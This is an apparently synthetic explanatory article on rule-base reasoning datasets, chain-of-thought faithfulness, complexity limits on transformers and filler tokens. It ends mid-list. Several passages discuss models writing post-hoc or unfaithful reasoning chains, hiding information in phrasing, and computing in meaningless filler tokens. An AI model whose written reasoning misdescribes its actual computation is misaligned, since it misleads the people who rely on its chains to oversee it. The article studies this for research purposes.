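# Backward Step-by-Step Inference, Direct Answers and the Faithfulness of Reasoning in Language Models

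## The task, the two ways of answering it, and what faithful means

A language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given some facts, some rules and a statement to check, it can answer "true" or "false" immediately, or it can write out intermediate steps first. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought, or more broadly a reasoning chain. Writing them often raises the share of correct answers. Even when the answer is correct, the text alone cannot show whether the model used the steps to reach it, because a model that already had the answer could write the same steps to match.

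Rule-based question answering is a good way to study this problem because an ordinary computer program can work out the correct proof of every answer. The model receives a statement and a rule base, which is a set of facts and if-then rules written in everyday sentences (papers often call it a theory). The model must decide whether the statement is true using only the rule base.

### Working forward and working backward

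A small rule base is enough to show how this goes:

- F1: Anne is kind.
- F2: Anne is cold.
- F3: Bob is young.
- R1: Kind and cold people are rough.
- R2: Rough people are quiet.
- R3: Young people are kind.
- R4: Quiet and young people are smart.

Consider the statements "Anne is quiet" and "Anne is smart". Logicians have two standard procedures for checking them.

Forward chaining starts from the facts. It applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until a pass yields nothing new. On the first pass, R1 applies to Anne, who is kind (F1) and cold (F2), so Anne is rough. R3 applies to Bob, who is young (F3), so Bob is kind. R2 and R4 do not apply because nobody is rough or quiet yet. On the second pass, R2 applies to Anne, who is now rough, so Anne is quiet. R1 still does not apply to Bob, who is now kind but not cold. On the third pass, only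 R4 could add anything, but it requires someone who is both quiet and young. Anne is not young and Bob is not quiet, so the procedure stops. It has found everything that follows from the rule base: Anne is rough, Bob is kind, and Anne is quiet. This list includes "Anne is quiet" but not "Anne is smart", and since the list is complete, no proof of "Anne is smart" exists.

Backward chaining starts from the statement and looks for what would prove it. For "Anne is quiet" it runs like this:

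1. "Anne is quiet" is not among the facts. R2 has "quiet" as its conclusion, so the procedure puts Anne into R2 and gets a new goal, "Anne is rough".
2. "Anne is rough" is not a fact either. R1 concludes "rough", and its two conditions become two goals, "Anne is kind" and "Anne is cold".
3. F1 settles the first goal and F2 the second. No goals remain, so "Anne is quiet" is true.

The search never touches Bob, R3 or R4. For "Anne is smart" it gets stuck:

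1. "Anne is smart" is not a fact. Only R4 concludes "smart", which gives the goals "Anne is quiet" and "Anne is young".
2. "Anne is quiet" succeeds by the three steps above.
3. "Anne is young" is not a fact, and no rule concludes that anyone is young. The goal fails.
4. No other rule concludes "smart", so the whole search fails.

If there had been a second rule for "smart", the procedure would have gone back and tried it. *Neural Unification for Logic Reasoning over Natural Language* (Picco, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of this backtracking. To prove "Bob is green", the search first tries a rule that smart people are green, but finds no support for "Bob is smart". It then goes back and tries a rule that rough people are green, and finds "Bob is rough" among the facts.

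They write the procedure with two functions over a rule base κ. The look-up f(q₀, κ) returns true if the query q₀ is among the facts and false otherwise. Unification, u(qₙ, κ) = qₙ₋₁, matches a query with a rule's conclusion, turning a query that needs n inference steps into one that needs n − 1. If u always picks the right rule, n rewritings followed by one look-up give the answer, f(uⁿ(qₙ, κ), κ). For "Anne is quiet", n is 2. The notation omits that a rule can replace one goal with two, as R1 does, so a working program has to keep a list of open goals and clear all of them.

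Forward and backward inference give the same verdicts on a rule base like this one but differ in how much they search. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) favours backward inference because it searches less.

### When no proof exists

The failed search for "Anne is smart" shows that the rule base does not prove the statement. Whether the statement then counts as false depends on convention.

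Under the closed-world assumption, the rule base states or implies everything that is true, so any statement it does not prove is false. "Anne is smart" is therefore false, and "Anne is not smart" is true. Under the open-world assumption, the rule base may be incomplete, and a statement is false only if the rule base proves its negation. Here it proves neither statement about Anne, so the correct label is "unknown".

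Negation as failure applies the closed-world convention to the conditions of rules. Suppose we add a rule R5, "Kind people who are not young are big". The condition "not young" holds for Anne because the attempt to prove "Anne is young" fails, so Anne is big. Under the open-world assumption, we can conclude nothing about Anne from R5, because nothing shows that she is not young. A new fact can also undo a conclusion that rests on a failed search. If we add "Anne is young", the proof that she is big fails, and "Anne is smart" becomes provable.

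The closed-world convention can clash with ordinary reading. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) gives the rule "If my car does not have gas then it is not working". From that sentence alone, a system with negation as failure concludes that the car is not working, because it cannot prove that the car has gas. A person would say that they do not know. So a model that misses a closed-world label may have followed the everyday convention instead of making a mistake in logic.

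### The RuleTaker and ProofWriter datasets

The same paper introduced RuleTaker, the dataset that most later work in this area builds on. A program generates a random rule base in logical notation, with 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules, runs forward chaining until it derives no new facts, and records the proofs. It then picks the questions, computes their labels, and turns everything into English with simple templates. Half of the rule bases give attributes such as "kind", "cold", "rough" and "quiet" to people with names such as Anne and Bob. The other half also have relations between animals, such as "The cat chases the dog". Each example consists of the rule base, one statement, and the label true or false under the closed-world assumption.

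Proof depth measures how hard a question is by the longest chain of rule applications in the shallowest proof. "Anne is kind" has depth 0 because it can be looked up, "Anne is rough" has depth 1, and "Anne is quiet" has depth 2. For each depth up to the dataset's limit, the program picks a provable statement, labelled true, and the negation of a provable statement, labelled false. It adds an equal number of statements that have no proof, leaving half unchanged and labelled false, and negating the other half and labelling them true. Blind guessing therefore scores 50%. The five datasets have depth limits of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 and contain 100,000 questions each, and their training and test sets share no rule bases. Clark and colleagues also made a set called ParaRules, in which crowdworkers reworded the sentences more freely, and tested on small hand-written rule bases about birds and electrical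 circuits.

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) extended the data in *ProofWriter* by attaching all possible proofs to every provable question. Some questions have more than 3,000. Each proof is a graph in which facts and rules alternate. For example, facts F1 and F2 lead to rule R1, which gives "Anne is rough", and that fact leads to rule R2, which gives "Anne is quiet". They also repaired the closed-world data, because a bug in the original generator had let through a few rule bases with more than one consistent assignment of true and false. Finally, they built an open-world version that adds a third label, "unknown", and allows negative facts and conclusions.

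When proofs are recorded, researchers can report both answer accuracy, the share of questions labeled correctly, and proof accuracy, the share whose proof matches a correct one. Tafjord and colleagues score a whole proof as zero if a single node is wrong.

Papers treat unprovable statements differently, which affects comparisons of results by depth. RuleTaker gives them the depth at which the search fails. "Anne is smart", for example, has depth 1 because "Anne is young" fails one rule down. Tafjord and colleagues put such questions in a separate row marked "N/A" in most of their results, so the same question can appear in different rows of two papers' tables.

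### Answering directly, explaining afterwards, writing the chain first

A direct answer is a label with no written steps before it. For example, given the rule base and the statement "Anne is quiet", the model outputs "true".

When a model also gives an explanation, it can write it before or after the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the usual designs. In predict-then-explain, the model produces an answer from the input, then an explanation from both the input and the answer. In explain-then-predict, the model writes the explanation first and predicts the answer from it. Self-rationalisation trains one shared system to produce both.

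*e-SNLI* (2018) compared the two orders on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. One system wrote its explanation after its label, with the label as part of the input. The other used one network to write an explanation and a separate one to choose the label from that explanation alone. This second system was slightly less accurate, but *e-SNLI* argues that its correct labels gave better grounds for trusting that they were reached for the right reasons.

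A current model that writes a chain of thought appears to follow the explain-then-predict order. But the same network writes both the chain and the answer, and the question is still in its input when it writes the answer.

### Four causal patterns

Suppose a model prints the R1 and R2 steps for "Anne is quiet" and then "true". At least four different causal processes could have produced that output.

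The question may cause the answer and the chain separately, with neither affecting the other. This is called the common-cause pattern. In that case, the model uses some shortcut to get from the statement to "true", and it also writes proof-like steps because texts of this kind usually contain them.

The answer may instead cause the chain. In that case, the model computes "true" internally before it writes anything, then writes steps that lead to that answer. If it had computed "false", it would have written different steps, perhaps including the claim that Anne is not cold.

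In the pattern most people imagine, the question affects the answer only through the reasoning chain. Changing "Anne is rough" to "Anne is not rough" in the middle of the chain would therefore change the final answer.

Finally, the chain and the question may both cause the answer. In that case, the model uses its steps but also uses the rule base directly, so corrupting a step only sometimes changes the answer.

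Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, use three of these patterns, which they call common cause, causal chain and full connection. They add a fourth, isolation, in which neither the chain nor the instruction affects the answer, but then set it aside. To classify a model, they change the chain while holding the instruction constant, then change the instruction while holding the chain constant. They use "instruction" to mean the task description, the worked examples and the wording, and they keep the underlying question the same. A causal chain in their sense therefore shows that the instruction has no detectable direct effect on the answer, but not that the question's facts and rules have none.

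They have no separate category for cases where the answer causes the chain. They interpret the common-cause pattern as "explaining", where the model writes a chain to suit a latent belief about the answer, and contrast it with "reasoning". *Correlation or Causation* (2025), which covers newer reasoning models, interprets the pattern the same way. This may well be right in many cases, but editing the text cannot confirm it. Changing the question changes the answer and altering the chain does not, whether the answer causes the chain or the two only share a cause. Distinguishing these cases requires changing the model's internal answer before it starts writing. The steps will then change if the answer causes the chain, but not if the two only share a cause.

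### Why writing the chain first is not enough

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a chain written before the answer does not necessarily contribute to it: "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one".

The reason is that a mechanism called attention lets the model draw on all earlier tokens when it produces each new one. When it produces "true" after a chain about Anne, it can use the chain, but it can also use F1, F2, R1, R2 and the statement itself directly, so the information need not pass through the written steps. Bao and colleagues point out that the architecture allows every left-to-right connection, and that a model may in practice use any subset of them on a given task.

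An engineer could try to close the direct route by blocking attention from the answer to the question. *CASE* (2026) shows why this is only a partial remedy. The block removes the explicit path but not the information already stored in the model's internal states at the positions of the chain, which the model computed while it could still read the question. For example, the state at the word "rough" might encode the answer "true" as well as the word's own meaning.

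A stricter method deletes the question and has the model answer from the text of the chain alone, much as the second network in *e-SNLI* does. The answer then depends on the chain, but the model may still have settled on an answer first and written the chain to support it. The method can't rule this out, because steps written to support "true" will lead any later reader to "true". In the *e-SNLI* data, for example, a reader can easily tell which label the large majority of explanations were written to support.

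Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, distinguish two routes from the prompt P to the answer A, one through the chain C and one that bypasses it. They set three conditions for a faithful chain.

- It is sufficient if H(A | C) is low, where H(A | C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who has the chain.
- It is complete if I(P; A | C) is close to zero, meaning that the prompt adds almost no information about the answer beyond what the chain already gives.
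- It is necessary if the answer depends causally on the chain, so that disturbing the chain changes the answer.

The R1 and R2 steps are sufficient for "Anne is quiet" because an outsider can conclude "true" from them. Completeness fails if the model's answer also depends on a remark in the prompt that the chain never mentions, such as one saying that a professor believes the statement. Necessity fails if the model still answers "true" after an experimenter deletes the steps. The three conditions are logically independent. Only necessity cannot be established from transcripts, however many there are, because testing it requires an intervention, a deliberate change made to see what the answer depends on.

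### Faithful, valid and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones, and most of this literature relies on that distinction. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. It can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning.

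Yu and colleagues use the definition of validity from logic, in which an inference is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. A chain is valid if every step follows from the rule base and the earlier steps. A program can check validity, and a survey can measure plausibility. Faithfulness is a relation between the chain and the model, so checking it requires evidence about the model.

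Here is a valid chain that is not faithful. The model writes: "Anne is kind and cold, so she is rough. Rough people are quiet, so Anne is quiet. True." Every step is correct. But suppose the model has learned from its training data to answer "true" whenever the attribute in the statement is the conclusion of some rule, and it answered "true" here only because "quiet" is the conclusion of R2. If we delete F2, Anne is no longer cold and the proof breaks, but this model still answers "true". Such shortcuts do occur. Clark and colleagues found that a model trained only on look-up questions had learned to call every statement false unless the rule base contained it word for word.

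A faithful chain can also be invalid. Asked whether Bob is quiet, a model writes: "Bob is young, so he is kind. Kind people are rough, so Bob is rough. Rough people are quiet. True." The second step misuses R1, which requires people to be cold as well as kind. If the model ignores that second condition, the chain describes its procedure accurately. The chain also lets a reader predict further errors. For example, this model should also call Bob smart, by R4.

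*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) sorts invalid chains by whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows. A chain that makes up the premise "Anne is young" and validly concludes from it that she is smart is called confabulation. A chain that finds Anne quiet, notes that nothing makes her young and still concludes that she is smart is called non-entailment. Both labels describe the text, and either kind of chain could be a faithful or an unfaithful report.

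Some papers treat validity as part of faithfulness. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) counts gaps and contradictions in a chain as a form of unfaithfulness, which would make the chain about Bob unfaithful even though it accurately reports the model's bad logic. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists four criteria: the steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the chain must disclose all the critical causes, and the reasoning must be sound. It then says that soundness is "not a strict requirement", since a model can itself reason incorrectly, but a few lines later it calls the criteria jointly necessary. The first position is better. If soundness were required, no one could faithfully explain a model's logical mistakes, and those are the cases where an explanation is most useful.

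Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from their distinction that people should not judge faithfulness by reading explanations, because doing so requires knowing how the model works, and someone who knew that would not need the explanation. They also warn researchers against comparing explanations with correct ones provided by humans, since that measures what the model should have done. The second warning applies to proof accuracy on rule bases. A chain that matches the recorded proof is valid, but the match is not evidence that the model used it. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes the same point with two definitions. Under the weaker one, a chain is faithful if its steps and solution agree with the true ones, but the paper notes that this cannot separate step-by-step reasoning from an explanation after the fact. Under the stronger one, a chain is faithful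 if the solution changes to follow a different middle step when that step is substituted for the original.

### Post-hoc chains

A post-hoc explanation is a chain produced to support an answer the model had already reached. Cox and colleagues call such an answer "pre-committed". Lanham and colleagues warn that a post-hoc chain is not necessarily unfaithful, and that an unfaithful chain is not necessarily post-hoc. A model might apply R1 and then R2 internally before writing anything, then write down exactly those two steps, which makes the chain post-hoc but accurate. A model might also need its chain to reach the answer, yet produce one that describes its computation inaccurately. For example, it might use the extra tokens for computation that the words do not describe, or hide information in its choice of phrasing.

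The accurate post-hoc chain is faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's wording, because it reflects the process, but not by the necessity condition of Jia and colleagues, because the answer would have been the same without it. This difference affects how to read experiments. If a model keeps its answer after someone deletes or corrupts the chain, the answer did not depend on those written steps. That result does not settle whether the steps misdescribed the computation, although Lanham and colleagues argue that there is no strong reason to believe a chain that doesn't affect the answer.

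Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that faithfulness is a yes-or-no property. An explanation only approximates what the model did and loses information, so a determined critic will always find an input where the two diverge. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, either for a particular model and task or for a region of inputs. For rule bases, it is natural to group inputs by proof depth. A model may not need a written chain to look up "Anne is kind", but may still depend on one for a statement whose proof is five rules deep.

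## What theory says about answering without written steps

When a model answers directly, it has to do all of its reasoning before it writes anything. Complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or hardware a problem needs, shows that there are limits to what a model can work out this way. These limits matter for faithfulness because a model can only have its answer before it starts writing if it can work the answer out without written steps. If a question is too hard for that, a model that reliably gets it right must be using what it writes.

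### How much work fits in one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, drawing on what the layer below computed for that token and the ones before it. To find that Anne is quiet, a model first has to combine "kind" and "cold" into "rough", then apply the rule about rough people. If one layer does the first step, a later layer has to do the second. A longer rule base gives the model more positions to work on at the same time, but it doesn't add layers, so it doesn't increase the number of steps that can build on one another.

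Theorists describe this kind of computation with Boolean circuits. A circuit is a network of gates that turns input bits into an output bit. Counting the gates gives the circuit's size. Its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through on its way from an input to the output. A threshold gate counts the 1s among its inputs and compares the total with a fixed number. For example, a gate that checks for "at most three ones" outputs 0 on the input 110011, which has four. AND and OR gates are special cases, since AND requires all the inputs to be 1 and OR requires at least one of them to be 1.

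TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input grows and their size grows at most polynomially, for example as n² or n³ for an input of length n. Each gate may take any number of inputs. A machine with enough parallel processors could solve these problems in a fixed number of rounds.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 when it answers in one pass. They assume that each number in the network has O(log n) bits, where n is the input length. That is enough to identify any position in the input but not to store a long input in one number. They use the uniform version of TC0, in which a single simple program can generate the circuit for every input length.

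### The argument about rule bases

A propositional rule has no variables, as in "If Anne is kind and Anne is cold, then Anne is rough". We can turn the rule "Kind and cold people are rough" into propositional rules by copying it once for each name in the rule base. Deciding what follows from such rules is in P, the class of problems that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time, because each pass of forward chaining either adds a fact or ends the procedure.

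It is also P-complete, meaning that every other problem in P can be translated into it by a very simple procedure. To see why, consider how to write a circuit as a rule base. An AND gate with inputs a and b and output c becomes three rules:

- If a is on and b is on, then c is on.
- If a is off, then c is off.
- If b is off, then c is off.

A NOT gate becomes two rules, and the circuit's inputs become facts. The statement "the output is on" then follows from the rule base exactly when the circuit outputs 1. Since we can unroll any polynomial-time program into a circuit of polynomial size, a method that can answer every question about rule bases can also compute the output of any such program.

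Merrill and Sabharwal list this problem, under the name Horn-clause satisfiability, among those that transformers cannot solve in one pass. Solving it means deciding whether a set of facts and if-then rules can all be true together. To test whether a rule base proves "Anne is quiet", we add "Anne is not quiet" and check for a contradiction.

The full argument has four premises:

1. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and log-size numbers, answering in one pass, can solve only problems in TC0.
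2. Deciding what follows from propositional rules is P-complete.
3. If a problem in TC0 is P-complete, then every problem in P is in TC0, and the two classes are equal.
4. TC0 and P are not equal.

It follows that no such transformer answers every rule-base question correctly without written steps.

The first three premises are theorems, but the fourth is a conjecture. Most complexity theorists believe it, because if it were false, every efficient computation could be done in a constant number of parallel rounds. As of August 2026 nobody had proved it, and the known techniques were far from a proof. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) improved a decade-old record, but only for circuits two layers deep, while premise 4 concerns every constant depth and every polynomial size.

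The conclusion is also only that each model has some input size at which it gets at least one question wrong. The argument doesn't establish what that size is or what share of questions the model would get wrong, which could be one in a billion or half.

### What written steps add

The theorem about TC0 covers a single pass. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, which starts again at the bottom layer. If the model writes "Anne is rough", the next pass can use that fact from the start instead of deriving it partway through the layers.

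Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. Let CoT(t(n)) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens on inputs of length n. Their main results are

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

TIME and SPACE are the sets of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve within the given number of steps and memory cells, respectively. The left side means that t(n) written tokens are enough to simulate t(n) steps of the machine. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the direction it moved in one step. Attention then searches the earlier tokens for the last symbol written at the current position on the tape.

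The right side limits what written steps can add. Under a second upper bound, a Turing machine can reproduce the whole process in about t(n)² + n² steps. With a polynomial number of written tokens, a model can therefore solve exactly the problems in P, which include inference over any propositional rule base.

| Written steps on an input of length n | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
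| None | Only problems in TC0 | Rule bases with a fixed limit on proof depth |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 | The same |
| About n | At least all regular languages | Tracking an object through n moves |
| About n² | At least directed graph connectivity | Rules with one condition each |
| Any polynomial | Exactly P | All propositional rule bases |

(A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. Graph connectivity asks whether a path leads from one point to another.)

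The second row holds because a fixed vocabulary allows only polynomially many chains of length log n. A circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the one the model would have written, so log n written steps add no power that a wide enough circuit lacks.

The positive results depend on somewhat idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal assume log-size numbers, attention that splits its weight equally among the best-matching tokens, and positions that attend only to earlier positions, not to themselves. They also let each layer select part of its input before the usual rescaling step. The upper bounds hold without these changes to the architecture.

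Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, get a similar result with numbers of constant precision, which is closer to real hardware. They show that a transformer can compute any circuit with T gates by writing T steps, one gate per token, using internal vectors whose length grows only with log n. Their construction stores the circuit's wiring in the numbers marking each position, so it needs a different transformer for each input length. Without written steps, or with about log n of them, a constant-precision transformer can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have AND, OR and NOT gates but cannot count.

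Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, study arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, with all numbers taken modulo a prime. They assume that TC0 differs from NC1, a class between TC0 and P. This assumption is stronger than premise 4. If it holds, no transformer with a fixed number of layers, log-size numbers and polynomial width can give the answers directly at every input size. But a transformer whose width stays constant as the problems grow can write out the solutions, with five layers for the arithmetic and four for the equations.

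These results all concern what a network could do with some setting of its weights. They don't show that training finds that setting, so two of the papers also report experiments. Feng and colleagues trained small transformers on a million examples per dataset. Three-layer models that wrote their steps were nearly perfect on all four tasks, while models of three to five layers that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy.

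Models trained on written steps get more information during training, which could explain their advantage. To test this, Li and colleagues gave a second group of models the same intermediate results as training labels, but did not let them write the results and read them back. These models still failed to combine a long list of permutations of five objects, and only the models that wrote their steps did well. Written steps also gave a large advantage on evaluating circuits, which is almost the same problem as answering questions about a rule base.

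### Why benchmark questions may escape the limit

The argument from P-completeness needs proofs that can get deeper without limit, while those in RuleTaker stop at depth 5.

The theorem does not apply when proof depth has a fixed limit. One pass of forward chaining needs two layers of gates. The first has an AND gate for each rule, to check its conditions, and the second has an OR gate for each possible conclusion, to check whether any rule produced it. Five passes need ten layers, however many facts and rules there are. Questions with proofs up to five steps deep are therefore in TC0. Theory gives no reason why a transformer with enough layers could not answer them all directly, but only experiments can show whether a trained model does.

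Even without a depth limit, a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy on nearly all the questions in a test. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, deal with this by defining a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that any constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can reach on it. P-completeness alone doesn't push the ceiling below 100%. On some tasks, however, the ceiling is no better than guessing. Their main example uses A5, the set of 60 even permutations of five objects, and asks for the combined result of a long random list of them. (This too depends on TC0 being smaller than NC1, since otherwise a shallow circuit could solve the task exactly.)

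He and colleagues trained small transformers on this task without written steps. Models with 2, 4 and 8 layers kept track of the running result for about the first 8, 30 and 110 permutations, respectively. With written steps, their models made no errors on lists of up to 128 permutations. When they replaced the steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%).

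They also gave the task in words to the open-weight Qwen3 models, which scored at most 3% without a chain of thought, even on lists of four. This is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because the models did just as badly on a version of the task that a shallow circuit can solve by counting. Their failure probably reflects what they learned in training more than any limit on what they can compute in one pass.

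### Adding depth instead of text

A model can also take more sequential steps by running the same layers several times before it outputs a token. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that such looped transformers can recognise all regular languages and decide graph connectivity if the number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the input length.

When every rule has a single condition, checking whether "young" leads to "quiet" means searching for a path, which is a connectivity problem. The looped model first records which points are one step apart. Each round then joins pairs of known paths, doubling the maximum length it can find, so ten rounds are enough for paths of about a thousand steps.

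The same result gives a bound for ordinary models. By their calculation, 32 layers are enough for graphs of up to 128 points, and 80 layers for graphs of up to 2.1 billion. These figures need some caution because the construction adds n³ blank tokens to the input for a graph of n points, or about two million for 128 points, and some of its attention heads can look ahead in the text, unlike those of ordinary language models. Still, the longest chain that RuleTaker's nine rules allow is far shorter than either limit.

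Rules with two conditions, such as "Kind and cold people are rough", are harder because a proof then branches instead of following a single path, so doubling the length of paths is not enough to tell whether a conclusion follows. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that looping log n times, or even some fixed power of log n times, does not solve every such problem unless P equals NC, the class of problems that parallel machines can solve very quickly. A model can solve them all if it can write polynomially many steps.

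Looping matters for faithfulness because it adds computation that is not written out. A model with more depth can answer more questions before it writes anything, so it needs its chain of thought for fewer tasks.

### Necessary steps that need not mean what they say

Suppose a task is too hard to do directly, but a model does well on it by writing steps first. He and colleagues prove that replacing the chain with text that doesn't depend on its content, such as dots or a copy of the question, lowers accuracy to the ceiling or below. Any accuracy above the ceiling must therefore come from the chain's content. In Jia and colleagues' terms, the chain is necessary, at least on average over the task.

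This does not make the chain an accurate report. He and colleagues note that none of their theorems require the chain "to be faithful or human-readable". In the constructions above, the chains of Feng and colleagues are ordinary lines of algebra that a person could check, while those of Li and colleagues are strings of gate values that carry out the whole computation but convey almost nothing to a human reader.

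A chain can also be readable and wrong. For example, a model that depends on a correct chain about Anne could be altered to swap the words "cold" and "quiet" when it writes, and to swap them back when it uses its own text. It would get the same answers as before, for the same reasons, and would still need every step. But it would now write that rough people are cold instead of quiet. The necessity theorem applies to both models because it concerns the information in the tokens, not their meaning in English.

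The theorem is also about a whole task rather than each question in it, so a model that needs written steps for a test's hard questions may not need them for the easy ones.

### Filler tokens

Some tasks get easier when a model produces extra, meaningless tokens before answering. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on the 3SUM problem. The input is a list of short digit sequences, and the model must decide whether any three of them add up to zero modulo 10 in every position. On lists of 12 three-digit sequences, models that answered immediately reached 66% accuracy, which is close to chance. Models that first produced a row of dots reached 100% after a fifth as many passes through the training data.

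The dots help because each one gives the network another position to compute in. At one dot, the network can add a pair of inputs, then check in the next layer whether a third input completes the sum. The final token can collect the results. To check that the network was using the dots, Pfau and colleagues froze the trained network and retrained only its last attention layer to answer with fewer of them. Accuracy rose with the number of dots allowed.

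They got this result only under fairly narrow conditions:

- The problem has to split into parts that don't depend on one another. Adding up every pair of inputs is such a problem, while following a long chain of rules is not.
- The inputs have to be hard enough. On lists of six, models learned the task without dots.
- The model needs the right training. Half of the training examples had dots, and the other half had written chains that listed the pair sums, which showed the model a method it could run in parallel. Models that trained on dots alone stayed at about 71%, no better than answering immediately. When the written chains instead had steps that depended on earlier steps, the models learned nothing they could use with the dots in eight of nine runs.

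Dots cannot replace written steps in general. They are the same whatever the model has computed, so they cannot carry a result back to the bottom layer. They add width to the computation but not depth, so a transformer with polynomially many dots still solves only problems in TC0. If TC0 and P differ, the content of the chain therefore has to matter for rule bases with unlimited proof depth. For rule bases with proofs at most five steps deep, theory allows a model to use its chain only as room to compute, even when the chain looks like a correct proof.

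Pfau and colleagues noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, the commercial models of the time, gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks, but they expected that to change if models were trained on suitable data. Newer models do gain. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) gave the open-weight models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 five worked examples that contained filler, then asked questions that require an intermediate result. On a two-step question about the positions of letters, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70%. When the task was to add two facts, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy only from 21.1% to 24.1%, while 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler placed before the question had no such effect, which fits the idea that the model uses the extra positions to work on the question.

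## How well models answer without written steps

Theoretical results don't rule out direct answers to questions with short proofs, and trained models have been giving such answers since 2020. A model can score well without working out the answers, because it can learn patterns in the data that happen to correlate with the right label.

### The first scores on rule bases

Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a transformer that reads a whole text at once, on the RuleTaker questions. For each question, the model outputs only a single number, which counts as "true" if it is above zero and "false" otherwise, so it cannot write out a proof. On new rule bases with proofs up to five steps deep, it answered 99.2% of the questions correctly.

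It also handled some proofs deeper than any in its training data. A model trained on proofs of up to three steps answered 97.6% of the five-step questions correctly. With only two-step proofs in training, accuracy fell to 71.1% at three steps and 37.2% at five.

To see what the model's answers depended on, Clark and colleagues took 5,904 provable statements from rule bases without negation and deleted the sentences of each rule base one at a time. When the deleted sentence had no part in the proof, the model correctly kept its answer more than 99% of the time. When every proof needed the deleted sentence, the correct answer became "false", but the model changed its answer only 81% of the time and otherwise still called the statement true.

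Accuracy was lower on the hand-written rule bases about birds and electrical circuits. The model trained on the deepest questions got at most one bird question wrong and scored between 92% and 98% on three of the four circuit sets. On the largest and most complex circuit set, it scored 76.7%. That set has 4,224 of the 5,270 hand-written questions, so accuracy over all of them is about 80%.

A model trained only on proofs of up to one step scored 97.5% on the same set, so depth doesn't explain the drop. Clark and colleagues traced nearly all the errors to questions about a rule's conclusion when the rule's conditions do not hold. The troublesome cases were about something other than the first thing named in those conditions. Their generator had hardly ever produced such questions, so the model had a weakness that its own test set could not reveal.

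Wording also affected accuracy. On rule bases that crowdworkers had reworded, the same model scored 66.6% overall and only 25.4% on four-step questions. Training on some reworded examples, along with proofs of up to three steps, raised the overall score to 98.8%.

### A network that could have learned the procedure and did not

These results fit two explanations. The model may have learned something like forward chaining, with a few gaps, or it may have learned cues that correlate with the right answer in data from one generator. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) designed a test that distinguishes between these explanations in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*.

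Their SimpleLogic problems are simpler than RuleTaker's. Each problem is about one person, Alice, and uses 5 to 30 attributes from a list of 150 adjectives. The rules have one to three conditions and no negation, all the sentences follow one template, and the proofs are at most six steps deep. They trained BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa.

"On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data" first proves that a BERT with n layers can, given the right weights, solve every SimpleLogic problem that needs at most n − 2 steps. The first layer sorts the text into facts, rules and query. Each later layer carries out one pass of forward chaining, and the last layer also checks whether the query is among the proved facts. A standard 12-layer BERT built this way solved every problem up to ten steps deep. If a trained BERT fails on six-step problems, the cause is therefore not a lack of capacity.

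The training data needed some thought. If we pick problems uniformly from everything SimpleLogic allows, over 99.99% of them have 30 attributes and 120 rules, because there are so many more ways to write a long rule base than a short one. Zhang and colleagues therefore sampled in two other ways:

- In rule-priority sampling, a program picks the numbers of attributes, facts and rules, fills them in at random, and runs forward chaining to find out whether the query is true.
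- In label-priority sampling, the program first decides at random which attributes are true, then picks facts and rules that agree with that decision.

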